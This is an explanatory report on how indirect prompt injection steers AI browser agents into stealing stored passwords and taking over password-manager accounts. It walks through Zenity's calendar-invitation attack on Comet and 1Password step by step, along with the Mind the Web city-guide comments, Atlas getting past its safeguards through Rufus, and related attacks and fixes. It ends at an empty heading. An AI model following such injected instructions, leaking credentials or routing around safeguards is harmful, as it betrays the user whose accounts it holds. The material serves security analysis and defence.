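# Credential theft through an AI agent's access to a password manager

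## Breaking a vault and misusing permitted access

A password manager is an application that generates passwords, stores them in encrypted form and enters them into websites for its user. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. An agentic browser has a built-in agent that reads pages, clicks, types and navigates for the user, and the user's password manager may well be open in the same window. Credential theft through an agent's access happens when an outsider steers the agent into revealing a stored password, entering one on the wrong website or handing over an account. The outsider uses access that the user has already given the agent, without breaking the manager's encryption or login, so only some of the manager's defences against theft still work.

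### How a password manager protects a login

A password manager stores its entries, called items, in an encrypted vault. An item might hold the username, password and web address for one account. The user opens the vault with a master password, which 1Password, the most common manager in the research, calls an "account password". The software turns the master password into an encryption key with a deliberately slow calculation, which slows a thief's guessing. 1Password uses the standard function PBKDF2.

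1Password also mixes in a Secret Key, a random string that the software generates on the user's device at sign-up. According to 1Password's security design white paper (2026), the random part has 26 characters from an alphabet of 31, which gives slightly more than 2^128 possibilities. Decrypting a vault requires the account password, the Secret Key and a copy of the encrypted data. A thief who copied everything on the company's servers would have only the encrypted data. The thief could not test guesses at the account password, because without the Secret Key a correct guess fails in the same way as a wrong one.

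A password manager decrypts passwords on the user's own device, so they must be readable there for some time. This happens during the unlocked session, the period after the user authenticates when the manager can use items without asking for the master password again. MITRE ATT&CK's *Credentials from Password Stores* (2021), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, warns that an open database may leave credentials in memory and recommends re-locking after a short timeout. Until the manager locks again, anyone who can operate it can use the items in it, however strong the cipher is.

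Two checks remain while the vault is open. One is domain matching, which limits autofill, where the manager enters a stored credential into a login form, to websites whose address matches the one saved with the item. Domain matching detects phishing sites, which imitate real ones, better than people do, because a lookalike address that fools a hurried reader still fails a string comparison. According to 1Password's August 2025 advisory on clickjacking, however, the extension can by default offer an item saved for auth.example.com on example.com and its other subdomains too. Users can set an item to match only the exact address.

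The other check is the user's input. 1Password promises in its guide to autofill security never to fill anything without that input, even when only one item matches, and counts it as protection against phishing. Once the user has filled an item, the company considers that item's security the user's responsibility.

Both checks depend on a browser the user can trust. The 1Password extension runs in a sandbox that scripts on web pages cannot reach, but 1Password tells its users that the extension "assumes that you trust your web browser". That assumption is unremarkable for a browser that acts only when its owner clicks.

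### How an agent reaches the vault

One way for an agent to reach a vault is through the password manager's website. 1Password users can view their vaults on the company's site, and an automatic sign-in setting lets an unlocked browser extension log them in there. Hall and Sen (2026), in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, written for the company, acknowledge that an agent in such a browser may be able to open the site, sign in using the existing session, view and edit items, and change account settings. The agent can attempt anything a signed-in person could do on the site.

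An agent can also trigger autofill on a login form without opening the vault page. The extension then passes the password to the form, so the agent doesn't need to read it. Domain matching still determines which sites can receive the password. Hall and Sen add that the extension fills or opens one item at a time and has no function for exporting a whole vault.

The remaining route is a tool that returns the secret as text. 1Password offers a command-line program for automating work with the vault. *Vault Raider*, a paper by Infantino, Ali and colleagues for the 2026 NDSS security symposium, reports that 1Password asks the user for approval the first time a process calls this program. After approval, the process can list items and read their contents in plain text, including an item that 1Password creates at sign-up and that contains both the master password and the Secret Key. No website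 is involved, so the manager has no address to match.

### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

None of these routes causes harm while the agent follows only its user. Other people usually take control of an agent through indirect prompt injection. They place instructions in content the agent reads during a task, such as an email, shared document, calendar entry or web page, so that the agent acts on them as if the user had given them. The attacker doesn't need an account on the user's machine or direct access to the password manager. A language model processes the user's request and this content together, and it cannot reliably tell which instructions the user authorized.

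This sort of failure has been known in computer security since 1988 as the confused deputy problem, in which a program is tricked into using its authority for someone else. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy recalls an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates users' code, kept usage statistics in a protected directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write files there. The same directory held the billing records. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the place to put some debugging output. The user could not have overwritten the file directly, but the compiler's permission allowed it to do so, and the company lost its billing information.

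Hardy explains that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. He finds the obvious repairs inadequate. The compiler could refuse the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and some users might have good reason to write to that directory. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between their two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that each identify a resource and carry permission to use it. With capabilities, a program can write the user's output only with a permission the user had. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) proposes the same remedy for AI agents.

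The comparison fits an agent that reads mail while a password manager is unlocked, because the agent acts with its user's authority on text that may come from a stranger. Hardy also remarks that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the program received its extra licence. Similarly, automatic sign-in is a sensible convenience in a browser that only a person operates, but it becomes a hazard once an agent shares that browser. The agent is harder to protect than the compiler because Tymshare's user could supply only a file name, while injected text can change the agent's task, which leaves far more bad inputs to anticipate.

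### Attacks on the manager and its interface

Hall and Sen argue that a steered agent does not break 1Password's cryptography, authentication or vault design, and that it stays within the limits of a session the user opened. A vendor has obvious reasons to say so, but the researchers who found the problem agree. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, which describes how a calendar invitation led the agentic browser Comet into a 1Password vault, also concludes that the attack required no software vulnerability. In three recent pieces of research, by contrast, the attacker had to defeat part of the password manager itself.

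*Exploiting Leakage in Password Managers via Injection Attacks* (Fábrega, Namavari and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024) describes attacks on the secrecy of the encrypted vault. "Injection" here means sharing an item with the victim, not prompt injection. The victim has to accept the item once, and afterwards the attacker can change it without further approval. Five of the ten managers examined regularly reported figures on the health of a vault, such as how many of its passwords were duplicates. An attacker able to see those figures, in most cases someone with access to the vendor's servers, could place guesses in the shared items, check whether the duplicate count rose and halve the list of candidates each time, reducing a thousand candidates to one in about ten rounds. Six managers leaked web addresses because they fetched a site's icon only once, so an attacker watching the network could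 tell from a missing request that the victim already had an item for that site. The attacks did not break the cipher, but they showed that a person who sees only encrypted data and traffic could still learn about the vault's contents. Many of the vendors have since deployed mitigations.

At the DEF CON conference in August 2025, independent security researcher Marek Tóth presented an attack that tricks users into clicking a password manager's autofill menu. Password manager extensions draw this menu inside the web page, and CERT/CC's *Multiple Password Managers Vulnerable to Clickjacking Attacks* (2025) explains that the page's own scripts can make it invisible while it still responds to the mouse. A hostile page lays the invisible menu over a cookie banner, and when the visitor clicks the banner, the manager fills in an item. A click on the menu is therefore not reliable evidence that the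 user wanted the item filled in.

Accounts differ on how much the attack exposed. The Hacker News (2025) reports Tóth's claim that one click anywhere on an attacker's website could give away card details, personal data, and logins with their one-time codes. According to 1Password's advisory, names and addresses could leak to any site, but filling card details already triggered a browser alert that no page can cover, and a login would fill only on the site saved with it, so a thief would also need control of that site. By default, however, logins also fill on the site's subdomains, so control of one neglected subdomain could be enough, which narrows the gap between the two accounts. By 22 August 2025, according to Malwarebytes' *Clickjack attack steals password managers’ secrets* (2025), five vendors had fixed the problem and three were working on it, while 1Password had classed the report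 as informative. 1Password then released optional confirmation prompts for more types of item, and argued that no comprehensive technical fix exists.

Infantino and colleagues attacked the way password managers check which application is requesting a credential. Their attacker has a malicious application on the victim's computer and waits for the password manager to be unlocked. On macOS, 1Password verifies an application's signature and identity before ordinary autofill, but its search window, Quick Access, made no such check and could not distinguish simulated key presses from real ones. The malicious application opened that window with simulated key presses, hid it behind a window of its own and copied out a username and password in 11 seconds on average. Other managers did check identity, but by a display name or window title that any application can change. On macOS, the user must grant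 the malicious application the Accessibility permission, which lets one program operate others. This makes the attack harder, but perhaps not by much, because about 20% of the 100 most popular free applications in Apple's store request the same permission. On Windows, the attack needs no special permission. Every vendor acknowledged the findings, and 1Password replied that the platforms restrict what it can do about them.

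Clickjacking and simulated key presses are hard to classify as either breaking a vault or misusing permitted access. Both depend on an unlocked session and make the manager perform its normal functions, so a test based on whether the encryption stayed intact would group them with the steered agent. It is more useful to ask whether the party operating the manager had the user's permission to do so. The malicious desktop application had no permission to use the vault and passed off its key presses as the user's. In clickjacking, the user operates the manager, but the page diverts their click, which makes the user the confused deputy. A steered agent does have permission, and it may be making the same clicks that the user wanted from it the day before.

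The difference matters when designing a fix. Infantino and colleagues built a prototype that detects simulated key presses and displays a warning, which would expose a hidden application. They concede that terminal programs and accessibility tools also simulate input. An agent that operates the desktop through simulated keys at its user's request would do the same, so the warning would appear whether or not the user wanted the action.

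### What the attacker gains

In the simplest case, the agent reads a password and exfiltrates it, meaning it sends the password to a place the attacker controls. The attacker can use the password until its owner changes it. A stolen one-time code lasts about 30 seconds and does not reveal the underlying secret from which the manager computes later codes. A quick attacker may still have time to use the code, since Infantino and colleagues extracted a username, password and code together in 15 seconds.

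When an agent enters a secret on an attacker's site, the login form sends it to the attacker. The agent does not have to send a message or open a suspicious link afterwards. A filter that looks for passwords in outgoing text could easily miss the theft, because passwords are expected in password fields.

Account takeover means gaining lasting control of an account, for instance by changing its password or obtaining its recovery details. The worst case is takeover of the password manager account itself, because all the others depend on it. An intruder needs both the account password and the Secret Key to open a 1Password account on a new device. Infantino and colleagues obtained both in about three seconds through the command-line program, using simulated key presses to approve the prompt.

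A fourth possibility is that an agent already signed in to an account makes a payment, forwards private mail or changes a delivery address on an attacker's instructions, without any credential leaking. Hiding the password from the agent doesn't prevent this. In 1Password's arrangement for Anthropic's model Claude, the extension fills a login that the user has authorised and Claude doesn't see the password, but Claude still ends up signed in. Passkeys, which replace passwords with cryptographic keys tied to one site, have a related limitation. 1Password concedes in its clickjacking advisory that although a passkey never leaves the manager, an attacker who controls the page where the user signs in could do plenty of damage regardless of the login method.

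### A bank login under three arrangements

Suppose a customer has saved her bank login in 1Password with the bank's real web address, and the browser extension is unlocked. She can fill in the login herself, let an agent trigger autofill, or let an agent read the password and type it.

| Protection | She autofills it | Agent triggers autofill | Agent reads and types it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locking the extension | Stops the fill | Stops the fill | Blocks reading through the extension's session, but cannot recall a password already read |
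| Domain matching | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
| User's input before filling | Her own click | The agent's click satisfies it | Not involved |
| Confirmation prompt for logins (optional) | Applies if switched on | Applies if switched on | Typing does not trigger it |
| The bank's own second factor | Applies | Applies, unless the manager fills the code too | Applies, unless the agent can read the code too |

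When a user logs in herself and lands on a copy of her bank's site at a similar address, the password manager's extension offers nothing to fill. She may take the missing suggestion as a warning, or grow impatient and paste the password in by hand. 1Password can warn her when she copies details from a login item or pastes into a password field on a site that the vault has no item for.

The fake bank still gets nothing when an agent triggers autofill. Injected instructions may send the agent there, but no saved item will match the site, however often the agent clicks. However, autofill no longer depends on the user's own input, which was supposed to show that a person wanted this login at this moment. Turning on the confirmation prompt for logins would let her decide again, provided that the agent cannot press the button. Hall and Sen state that web pages can neither hide nor overlay 1Password's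 prompts for cards and contact details, but this assurance covers only web pages. Infantino and colleagues approved a command-line prompt with simulated keystrokes, which suggests that software with control of the whole desktop is harder to defend against. At the real bank, a correct fill leaves the agent inside her account, where it could still follow an injected instruction to move money.

An agent that reads the password, on the vault's web page or through the command line, can type it into any form it has open. The extension compares addresses when it autofills, not when the agent types, and 1Password describes its warnings only for copying and pasting. Whether the fake bank gets the password therefore depends on the agent's judgement of the page. The real bank may ask for a one-time code before it lets the thief in. If the customer keeps her codes in the same item as the password, the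 agent can read the code too.

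## A calendar invitation that led the Comet browser into a 1Password vault

Of the three routes, an agent that can read a stored password gives an attacker the most direct one. Zenity Labs demonstrated it on Comet, the agentic browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. In the demonstration, a stranger sent the victim a meeting invitation. When the victim asked Comet to deal with it, Comet sent the stranger a username and password from the victim's 1Password vault. A longer version of the attack took over the whole 1Password account.

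Zenity, the company behind the laboratory, sells security products for AI agents. Zenity (2026) announced the research on 3 March 2026, using the name PleaseFix for attacks of this kind on agentic browsers generally and PerplexedBrowser for those on Comet. PleaseFix alludes to ClickFix, a scam in which a fake error message persuades someone to run a harmful command on their own computer. In PleaseFix, the attacker deceives the agent instead of a person. PerplexedBrowser includes an attack on the user's local files as well as the one on the password manager.

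### From the invitation to the stolen password

Two default settings in 1Password, automatic sign-in and the length of the unlocked session, made the vault easy to reach. In the configuration that Zenity Labs tested, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours, so someone who unlocked it at the start of a working day might not have to do so again until the end. 1Password always locks when the user quits the browser, but people tend to leave a browser open while they work.

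Automatic sign-in works only after one full manual login. In a 2024 thread on 1Password's forum, *Not seeing the automatic 1P website login indicated in latest blog post*, a customer describes entering an email address, Secret Key, password and two-factor code the first time. When the customer signed out and returned to the login page, the unlocked extension logged them in automatically. A 1Password employee confirmed that this was expected. Later logins in the same browser apparently did not repeat the two-factor check.

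The attack starts when the user asks Comet to handle the invitation. Comet needs permission to read the calendar and respond to events, which the user has good reason to grant. The invitation begins with ordinary meeting details. The attacker's instructions are much further down in the description, where a person skimming it probably won't look, but Comet processes all of it. Anyone who can send the victim an invitation can supply this text.

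Comet then treats the attacker's instructions as part of its job, a case of indirect prompt injection. Zenity Labs calls the result "intent collision". The agent merges the user's request and the attacker's text into one plan, in which each action looks like a reasonable continuation of the last. The attacker needs no extra permission because Comet had no firm boundary between a request from its user and text from a stranger. According to The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser*, the researchers extracted Comet's system prompt, the standing instructions from its maker, and fitted the invitation to what they learned. An attacker would have to repeat some of that work for another browser, but could presumably send one successful invitation to many Comet users.

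Under the plan, Comet visits a page that the attacker controls and then the 1Password website. Comet can reach the login page because it has general permission to open any site in the user's browser, with the user's existing logins. Because the extension is unlocked and automatic sign-in is on, 1Password then signs Comet in as the user without asking for a password, Secret Key or code.

Inside the vault, Comet searches for an item, opens it for editing and reveals the password. It can do this because any signed-in user can view their own items. The website hides a password until the user clicks to reveal it, which protects against someone looking over the user's shoulder but not against an agent that can click the same button. The username and password are now in Comet's working context, the text the model processes to decide what to do next.

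Comet sends out the username and password by opening a web address on the attacker's server that contains them. The server logs the request, and the attacker reads the log. Comet needs only the permission to load a web page, which no browser asks the user to confirm. All of this happens in the background, and the user doesn't see it unless they open Comet's side panel. Comet then returns to the calendar and reports that it has dealt with the meeting.

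Accepting a meeting requires access only to the calendar, but Comet could also open the vault because its permissions came with the browser and were not limited to what the task needed. Zenity Labs calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim clicks on nothing malicious and approves nothing, although the victim does have to ask Comet to handle the invitation. The researchers demonstrated the attack on a vault item they had set up themselves. They give no success rate and report no thefts from real users. However, Perplexity and 1Password both acknowledged the findings, which is stronger evidence than a security company's own video.

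### From one password to the whole account

1Password asks for the Secret Key when someone signs in on a new device or browser. Once they are signed in, the 1Password website can show them the key so that they can set up another device, such as a new phone. An agent in the same session can read it too.

In the longer attack, Comet went to the account settings and started changing the password. This required the current password, which neither Comet nor the attacker knew, so Comet had the extension fill it in. Domain matching allowed this because the login and the page both belonged to 1Password. Comet then entered a new password chosen by the attacker. After a password change, 1Password prompts the user to download an Emergency Kit, a recovery document for owners who lose access. Comet took the account's email address and full Secret Key from there and sent both to the attacker by opening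 another web address. Together with the new password, these gave the attacker all three things that 1Password asks for on a new computer.

This version used two more permissions than the first, to change account settings and to trigger autofill. The old password never had to pass through the model, so hiding stored passwords from Comet would not have been enough to protect the account.

The thief now has every login in the vault, along with the private notes, recovery codes and the API keys that programs use as passwords. The owner no longer knows the vault's password.

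Multi-factor authentication would have stopped the takeover at its last stage, when the attacker signs in from a new device and 1Password requires a second factor that the stolen details don't include. Single sign-on, where employees log in through their company's central account, would have stopped it earlier. Zenity Labs explains that users under that arrangement cannot reset their own password without an administrator's approval. Neither measure prevents the theft of an individual item, because Comet reads it in a browser where the user is already signed in, and the attacker never needs to log in to 1Password.

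Even against the takeover, a second factor offers only limited protection. It would have kept the attacker out, but Comet could still have changed the password, and the owner might then have had trouble getting back in. The protection also depends on the agent being unable to get the codes. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026) describes a later Zenity demonstration in which an agent got past multi-factor logins on other services by waiting for one-time codes to arrive by email. Zenity Labs seems to have inferred the protection from 1Password's login rules, since it doesn't report trying the attack on an account with either measure in place.

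### What 1Password had promised about Comet

1Password and Perplexity announced their partnership on 17 September 2025. The partnership prompted the researchers to investigate, and they reported the attack less than seven weeks after the announcement. In the announcement by 1Password (2025), Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, described the combination as "effortless, productive, and secure by default".

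In *1Password now available in Comet, the AI-powered browser by Perplexity*, Srinivas (2025), 1Password's vice-president for product and AI, set out the principle that raw credentials should never enter a language model's context. He wrote that the extension would fill in credentials on Comet's behalf, so the model would not receive them. He also wrote that filling would depend on a deterministic notification and an "explicitly user driven action", not on a model's estimate of what the user wanted.

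Zenity's demonstration still put a password into the model's context. Srinivas's assurance concerned autofill, but Comet stole the password by reading it on the vault's web page, after the same extension had signed it in. His statement about autofill may have been accurate, but a customer could reasonably have taken it as a promise about Comet and the vault in general. He had also written that protecting credentials in Comet was as simple as adding 1Password.

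Contrary to the assurance about user-driven filling, even autofill ran without any action by the user when Comet triggered it during the password change. The extension presumably kept the old password from the model, as Srinivas had described, but the attacker still took over the account.

The September announcement promised users clear control over what an AI could access and when. In November 2025, Comet users could lock the extension, but 1Password had not yet added the setting that turns off automatic sign-in.

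### Whether the attack bypassed a security control

Hall and Sen responded for 1Password on 30 January 2026. They called the problem an "ecosystem-level risk" of AI-assisted browsing and stated that the attack bypassed none of the company's security controls. They said customers may be exposed if they use an agent that can navigate the web by itself, the agent reads content they do not control, and the extension is unlocked at the time. Most people who use 1Password normally in an agentic browser probably meet these conditions.

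Hall and Sen also cite real limits on what a steered agent can do, but most of them apply to autofill, and Comet went through the website. Domain matching doesn't stop an agent from reading a password in the vault and sending it out. The extension asks for confirmation before it fills in credit cards and contact details, but a signed-in user can view items in the web vault without filling anything in. The lack of a bulk export would slow down an agent collecting every item, but the agent can still open them one by one, and after a takeover the attacker can browse the vault at leisure.

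Locking the extension is a stronger limit, because it works regardless of what an agent has read. The protection lasts only while the extension stays locked, so Hall and Sen advise users to choose a shorter timeout and to lock the extension before browsing untrusted content. The second recommendation is hard to follow with an agent that reads email and invitations, because nearly all of its work involves content from other people.

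Zenity Labs accepted much of 1Password's case, including that the weakness was not specific to 1Password, but it objected to the default settings. 1Password had added settings that would have stopped the attack, but users had to turn them on. Automatic sign-in and the long unlock period stayed in place for everyone who didn't change them.

1Password is narrowly right that Comet bypassed no control, because Comet did only what a signed-in user may do. But customers learn little from that, because 1Password had chosen to let an unlocked extension open the web vault without a further check. It could reverse that decision without waiting for anyone to solve prompt injection. Perplexity arguably bears more of the responsibility, because the attack would have ended at the calendar if Comet had ignored the instructions in the invitation.

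Stricter defaults for everyone would mean extra logins, with little gain in safety, for the many 1Password customers who use browsers without an agent. But 1Password had released its extension for Comet as part of a partnership, so it might have chosen stricter defaults for Comet alone.

### The fixes and the steps they stop

Zenity Labs reported the vault attack to 1Password and Perplexity on 3 November 2025. 1Password acknowledged the report the next day. On 24 November it concluded that its product had no vulnerability, but said the report had contributed to upcoming security changes. Perplexity acknowledged the problem on 4 December, when it was already working on a fix, and met the researchers on 17 December to discuss it.

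1Password (2025) announced the new setting for automatic sign-in in its notes for that month. Hall and Sen's advisory, which publicly explained the risk, followed on 30 January 2026, so customers had the setting for about a month or more without knowing why they might need it. Perplexity introduced its measures on 13 February, and Zenity published on 3 March, 120 days after its first report.

| Fix | Step it stops | Must the user set it up? | What it leaves open |
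|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password: turn off automatic sign-in | The silent login to the web vault | Yes | A login by autofill, or a vault page that is already open |
| 1Password: ask before filling logins | The agent's use of autofill to log in or to confirm a password change | Yes | Reading items once the vault is open |
| 1Password: a shorter unlock period (an older setting) | The login to the vault, once the time has run out | Yes | An attack within the period |
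| Perplexity: better detection of injected instructions | Comet's adoption of the attacker's plan | No | Instructions that the detector misses |
| Perplexity: stricter confirmation of sensitive actions | Actions that Comet recognises as sensitive, such as a password change | No | A user who approves without checking |
| Perplexity: block the agent on chosen sites | The visit to the 1Password website | Yes | Autofill on sites that are not on the list |

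According to Zenity Labs, the new sign-in setting and the confirmation for logins would together have made the attack impossible. If automatic sign-in were turned off without the confirmation, an agent could still try to have the extension fill in 1Password's login form. The confirmation guards against this, but it would not stop automatic sign-in from opening the vault. It appears in a pop-up that Comet cannot see, so the browser should not be able to approve its own request.

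The two settings would give less protection to a user who had logged in to the web vault manually and left it open in another tab. Comet could read an item there without a new login or autofill, at least until the website's auto-lock timer ran out. Administrators of team accounts can decide whether team members may use automatic sign-in at all, which gives them firmer control than individual users have.

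Of Perplexity's measures, the researchers prefer the list of blocked sites because it works regardless of what the model has read or how attentive the user is. A single entry for 1Password would have stopped this attack. Perplexity's other hard limit barred Comet from opening files on the user's computer, a restriction that The Decoder notes was applied by default. Such rules are difficult to write. Zenity got past the first version by writing a file's address another way, and Perplexity shipped a second fix in February 2026. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes a further, similar bypass. It reports none for the list of blocked sites, but that list also has to recognise an address in whatever form the agent uses.

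### Automatic sign-in after the disclosure

Automatic sign-in also had a flaw unrelated to agents. To log a user in, the 1Password website requests authentication details from the extension, which must restrict which pages can receive them. 1Password disclosed in advisory 202606 that the extension had trusted any page on the company's .com, .ca and .eu domains. Some of those addresses hosted test systems, and others carried marketing material on outside platforms. An attacker who broke into one of the marketing sites could have added a page that requested the details. Guy Fischman reported the flaw through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws to companies, and demonstrated it with content in an environment he controlled. According to 1Password, no real site was compromised.

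1Password fixed this flaw for everyone and asked customers only to keep the extension up to date. From version 8.12.21, the extension gives the details only to pages that handle the login, and 1Password's servers check separately that each session goes to the intended page. The fix would not have stopped Comet, which logged in through the genuine login page, as the feature was designed to allow. Fischman's flaw required a compromised website but no agent, whereas Zenity's attacker only needed to send the invitation to the email address of someone who used Comet.

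Both advisories say, in almost the same words, that the issue "does not break 1Password's cryptography, authentication model, or vault design". In advisory 202606, 1Password also admits that the extension trusted more pages than it needed to, and describes the fix. 1Password evidently considers some problems worth fixing for every customer even when those three parts are sound. Their soundness is therefore a weak reason for having left automatic sign-in enabled in Comet.

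By late July 2026, 1Password had temporarily disabled the feature, according to an employee's reply in the forum thread *'Unlock 1Password.com using the extension' function missing* (hegguardo, 2026). The user who started the thread had asked why the feature had stopped working and disappeared from the browser settings. That user had version 8.12.28 of the extension, which is newer than the one with the 202606 repair, so the shutdown seems to have been a further step. Without automatic sign-in, a steered agent has to get into the web vault by autofill or find it already open. The shutdown doesn't shorten the eight-hour unlock or settle what the default will be if the feature returns.

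Other changes since then affect the attack only marginally. On 29 July, 1Password's community manager 1P_SimonH (2026) announced in *1Password in the browser 8.12.32-26* that the extension now blocks attempts to paste the Secret Key into a website. This should help against phishing pages that ask for the key, but Comet sent the key out as part of a web address rather than pasting it into a form. According to 1Password's *Product updates*, version 8.12.38 fixes a fault that sometimes kept an account's auto-lock policy from applying after an update. A company that had shortened the unlock period to defend against steered agents may therefore have had less protection than it thought.

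When The Decoder covered the research, Comet users still had to fill in the list of blocked sites themselves. In its later overview, Zenity says Perplexity put a hard boundary around the user's files but mentions none around the vault.

### The same method on other browsers

Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury and researcher Stav Cohen presented further PleaseFix attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. They had tested Comet, OpenAI's Atlas, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Google Chrome with Gemini, and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports more than 20 security issues in total, some of which could expose password managers. SC Media lists the 1Password takeover among the results for Comet and reports that the researchers could steal all the passwords in the account. Zenity had shown an attack with the same result in March, when it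 demonstrated the theft of one item and then of the account.

The attack on Claude relied on its access to email and needed no password manager. A malicious email reached the victim's inbox, and the victim asked Claude to summarise recent messages. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes how the attacker could then copy the victim's mail, share their Google Drive files and take over their Slack and X accounts. To take over an account, the attacker started a login or a password reset, and the agent watched the mailbox for the verification code and passed it on. Someone who had followed all of Hall and Sen's advice and kept 1Password locked could still have lost those accounts.

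According to Zenity, the Claude attack worked even in the mode where the agent is supposed to ask before acting. Anthropic received the reports in December 2025 and January 2026 and classified them as "informative". SecurityWeek described the findings as still unpatched in August.

In the Atlas demonstrations, the attacker used the victim's logged-in accounts without learning any password. A comment under a post on X led the agent to a hostile page, and from there it sent phishing messages to the victim's WhatsApp contacts. In another test, the agent filled an Amazon cart and changed the delivery address, but OpenAI's safeguards, which governed what Atlas could click, stopped it from completing the purchase. The agent then asked Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, which OpenAI did not control, to place the order. Gulf News reports that Rufus did so without receiving any injected instructions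 itself. OpenAI replied that prompt injection was an area of active research and that it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year. It had also announced that it would retire the browser.

Zenity also showed that Comet could open services running on the user's own computer and, through them, give an attacker remote control of the machine. An attacker with this control might not need the web vault, since Infantino and colleagues had already shown that a program on the computer could operate an unlocked password manager. In another attack, Zenity planted false entries in the browser history, which agents later treated as facts about the user. These entries remain until the user clears the history, so a harmful instruction can be planted long before the task that triggers it.

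The press reports differ on which browser held up best. SC Media singles out Chrome with Gemini, while Gulf News reports that the researchers thought Atlas had the most robust protections. Success rates for each browser would help to settle this. According to SC Media, only Google patched every flaw Zenity reported to it, while the other companies replied that they could not reproduce some of the flaws, did not consider them worth fixing or already knew of them. In its own account of the conference, Zenity (2026) adds that some vendors treated the behaviour as intended functionality.

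## Passwords saved in the browser and web pages that redirect the agent

Many people save their passwords in the browser instead of a separate manager such as 1Password. The browser fills in these logins on later visits, so an agent working in that browser can use them too. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) showed that a stranger could steal a saved password by planting instructions on a website the agent was reading. They assume an attacker who can post on a public site but cannot run code on the victim's computer, change the user's request or see the agent's reasoning.

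### Four agents and a city guide

The researchers, from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, tested four agents that operate websites. The agents differ mainly in how much of the user's own browser they share.

| Agent | Where it runs | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Do Browser | In the user's own browser, as an extension | Existing logins and saved passwords, plus local files if the user allows it |
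| Browser Use | In a fresh browser on the user's computer | Logins made during the task, plus local files by default |
| OpenAI Operator | In a remote browser | Logins the user enters, which it can keep between sessions |
| OpenOperator | In a remote browser that keeps nothing | None of the user's logins or files |

For the tests, the researchers built City-Explorer, a harmless-looking guide to European cities where visitors could leave comments as text or images. They posted comments containing instructions presented as help with the agent's task, then gave the agents ordinary jobs such as summarising the page. The agents acted on the comments, another case of indirect prompt injection.

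Shapira and colleagues describe nine kinds of attack, from making an agent abandon its task to having it join a video call with the user's camera on. The credential attack requires either a saved password that the browser will fill in or a signed-in session that lets the agent reset a password. They judged every agent except OpenOperator to be exposed to this attack, but demonstrated it only on Do Browser and only with a saved password.

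In that demonstration, the planted instructions directed Do Browser to a Facebook login form, where the browser had filled in the saved username and password of a test account. Do Browser made the hidden password visible and sent the login to a server that the researchers controlled. To do this, the agent needed permission to open another site, use the browser's autofill, alter the page and send data to an address the attacker chose. Extension-based agents typically have all of these permissions because they need them to fill in forms and move between sites for their users.

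### Why an agent can read a masked password

A password field's type, set in the page's code, tells the browser to show dots instead of characters. This hides the password from someone looking at the screen, but the form still contains the actual characters because the browser must send them to the website at login. Software that can inspect the page's elements can read the characters there, or change the field's type so that the browser displays them as ordinary text. Do Browser revealed the Facebook password by unmasking the field.

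Ordinary browser extensions can exploit the same weakness. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *From ********* to EZacces$!* identifies popular websites where an extension could extract passwords, credit card numbers and social security numbers from the page's code. That attack requires a malicious extension on the victim's computer, whereas Do Browser was a legitimate extension and the attacker only had to get it to read some text.

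Whether an agent can read the password therefore depends partly on how it perceives the page. Operator works from screenshots, which would show the same dots a person sees, but many sites have a button that reveals the password, and Operator could presumably click it. Do Browser and Browser Use can both read the page's code.

Even those two cannot open the browser's password store and copy everything. According to Shapira and colleagues, an agent has to use autofill, which means visiting each site's login page. The attacker has to guess where the victim has accounts, but Facebook is a fairly safe guess.

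Domain matching gave no protection here, because the password leaked after the browser had correctly filled it into the real Facebook's form. A separate password manager also puts the password into the page's form, so the password could leak in the same way unless the manager or the browser keeps the agent from reading the field before the form is sent. Shapira and colleagues tested only the browser's own autofill, but their result weakens the assumption that an agent that only triggers autofill never sees the password.

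### How often the attack worked

*Mind the Web* provides evidence that the Facebook password theft can work, but it gives no success rate for it. The abstract mentions password leakage in the same sentence as success rates of 80–100%, but those rates are for other attacks. Shapira and colleagues measured them on Browser Use with several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in 20 trials for each combination of attack and model. Attacks that disabled the agent or redirected it to another website succeeded in 90–100% of trials, and attacks that stole a local file or posted on social media succeeded in 80–100%.

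The small number of trials also makes the success rates uncertain. An attack that works in 16 of 20 trials could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The researchers sometimes had to reword the more complex instructions for a particular model, so the rates probably describe an attacker who has practised on the same model as the victim's. The tests date from the first half of 2025 and used models that their makers have since replaced, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The finding about password fields should hold for longer, because it depends much more on how web pages handle forms than on the model.

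Operator had more safeguards than the others. For example, it usually asked the user before submitting anything. Shapira and colleagues found it much harder to make Operator post a comment without that confirmation. They succeeded when the user had asked for a summary, said they would be away and told Operator to handle the job from end to end. Operator treated this permission to finish the summary alone as covering the comment too. A confirmation that the model can skip is weaker than one the browser enforces, especially for people who delegate a task because they don't want to watch it.

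Of the defences Shapira and colleagues propose, a list of permitted websites would have been the most direct way to stop the Facebook theft, because summarising a city guide requires neither Facebook nor the attacker's server. They acknowledge that such limits can get in the way of legitimate work, and it would be hard to list in advance every site an agent might need to compare flights or research a purchase. They also suggest a second model that judges whether the agent's proposed next action follows from the user's request. It would receive only the request and the proposed action, not the web page, so the planted comment could not influence it directly. They did not test either defence. Browser Use's response to their report also favoured limiting access, through lists of permitted sites and accounts with few privileges.

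A user can get much of the same protection by running the agent in a separate browser profile with no saved passwords, but the agent then can't log in anywhere without the user's help.

### Taking over an account by resetting its password

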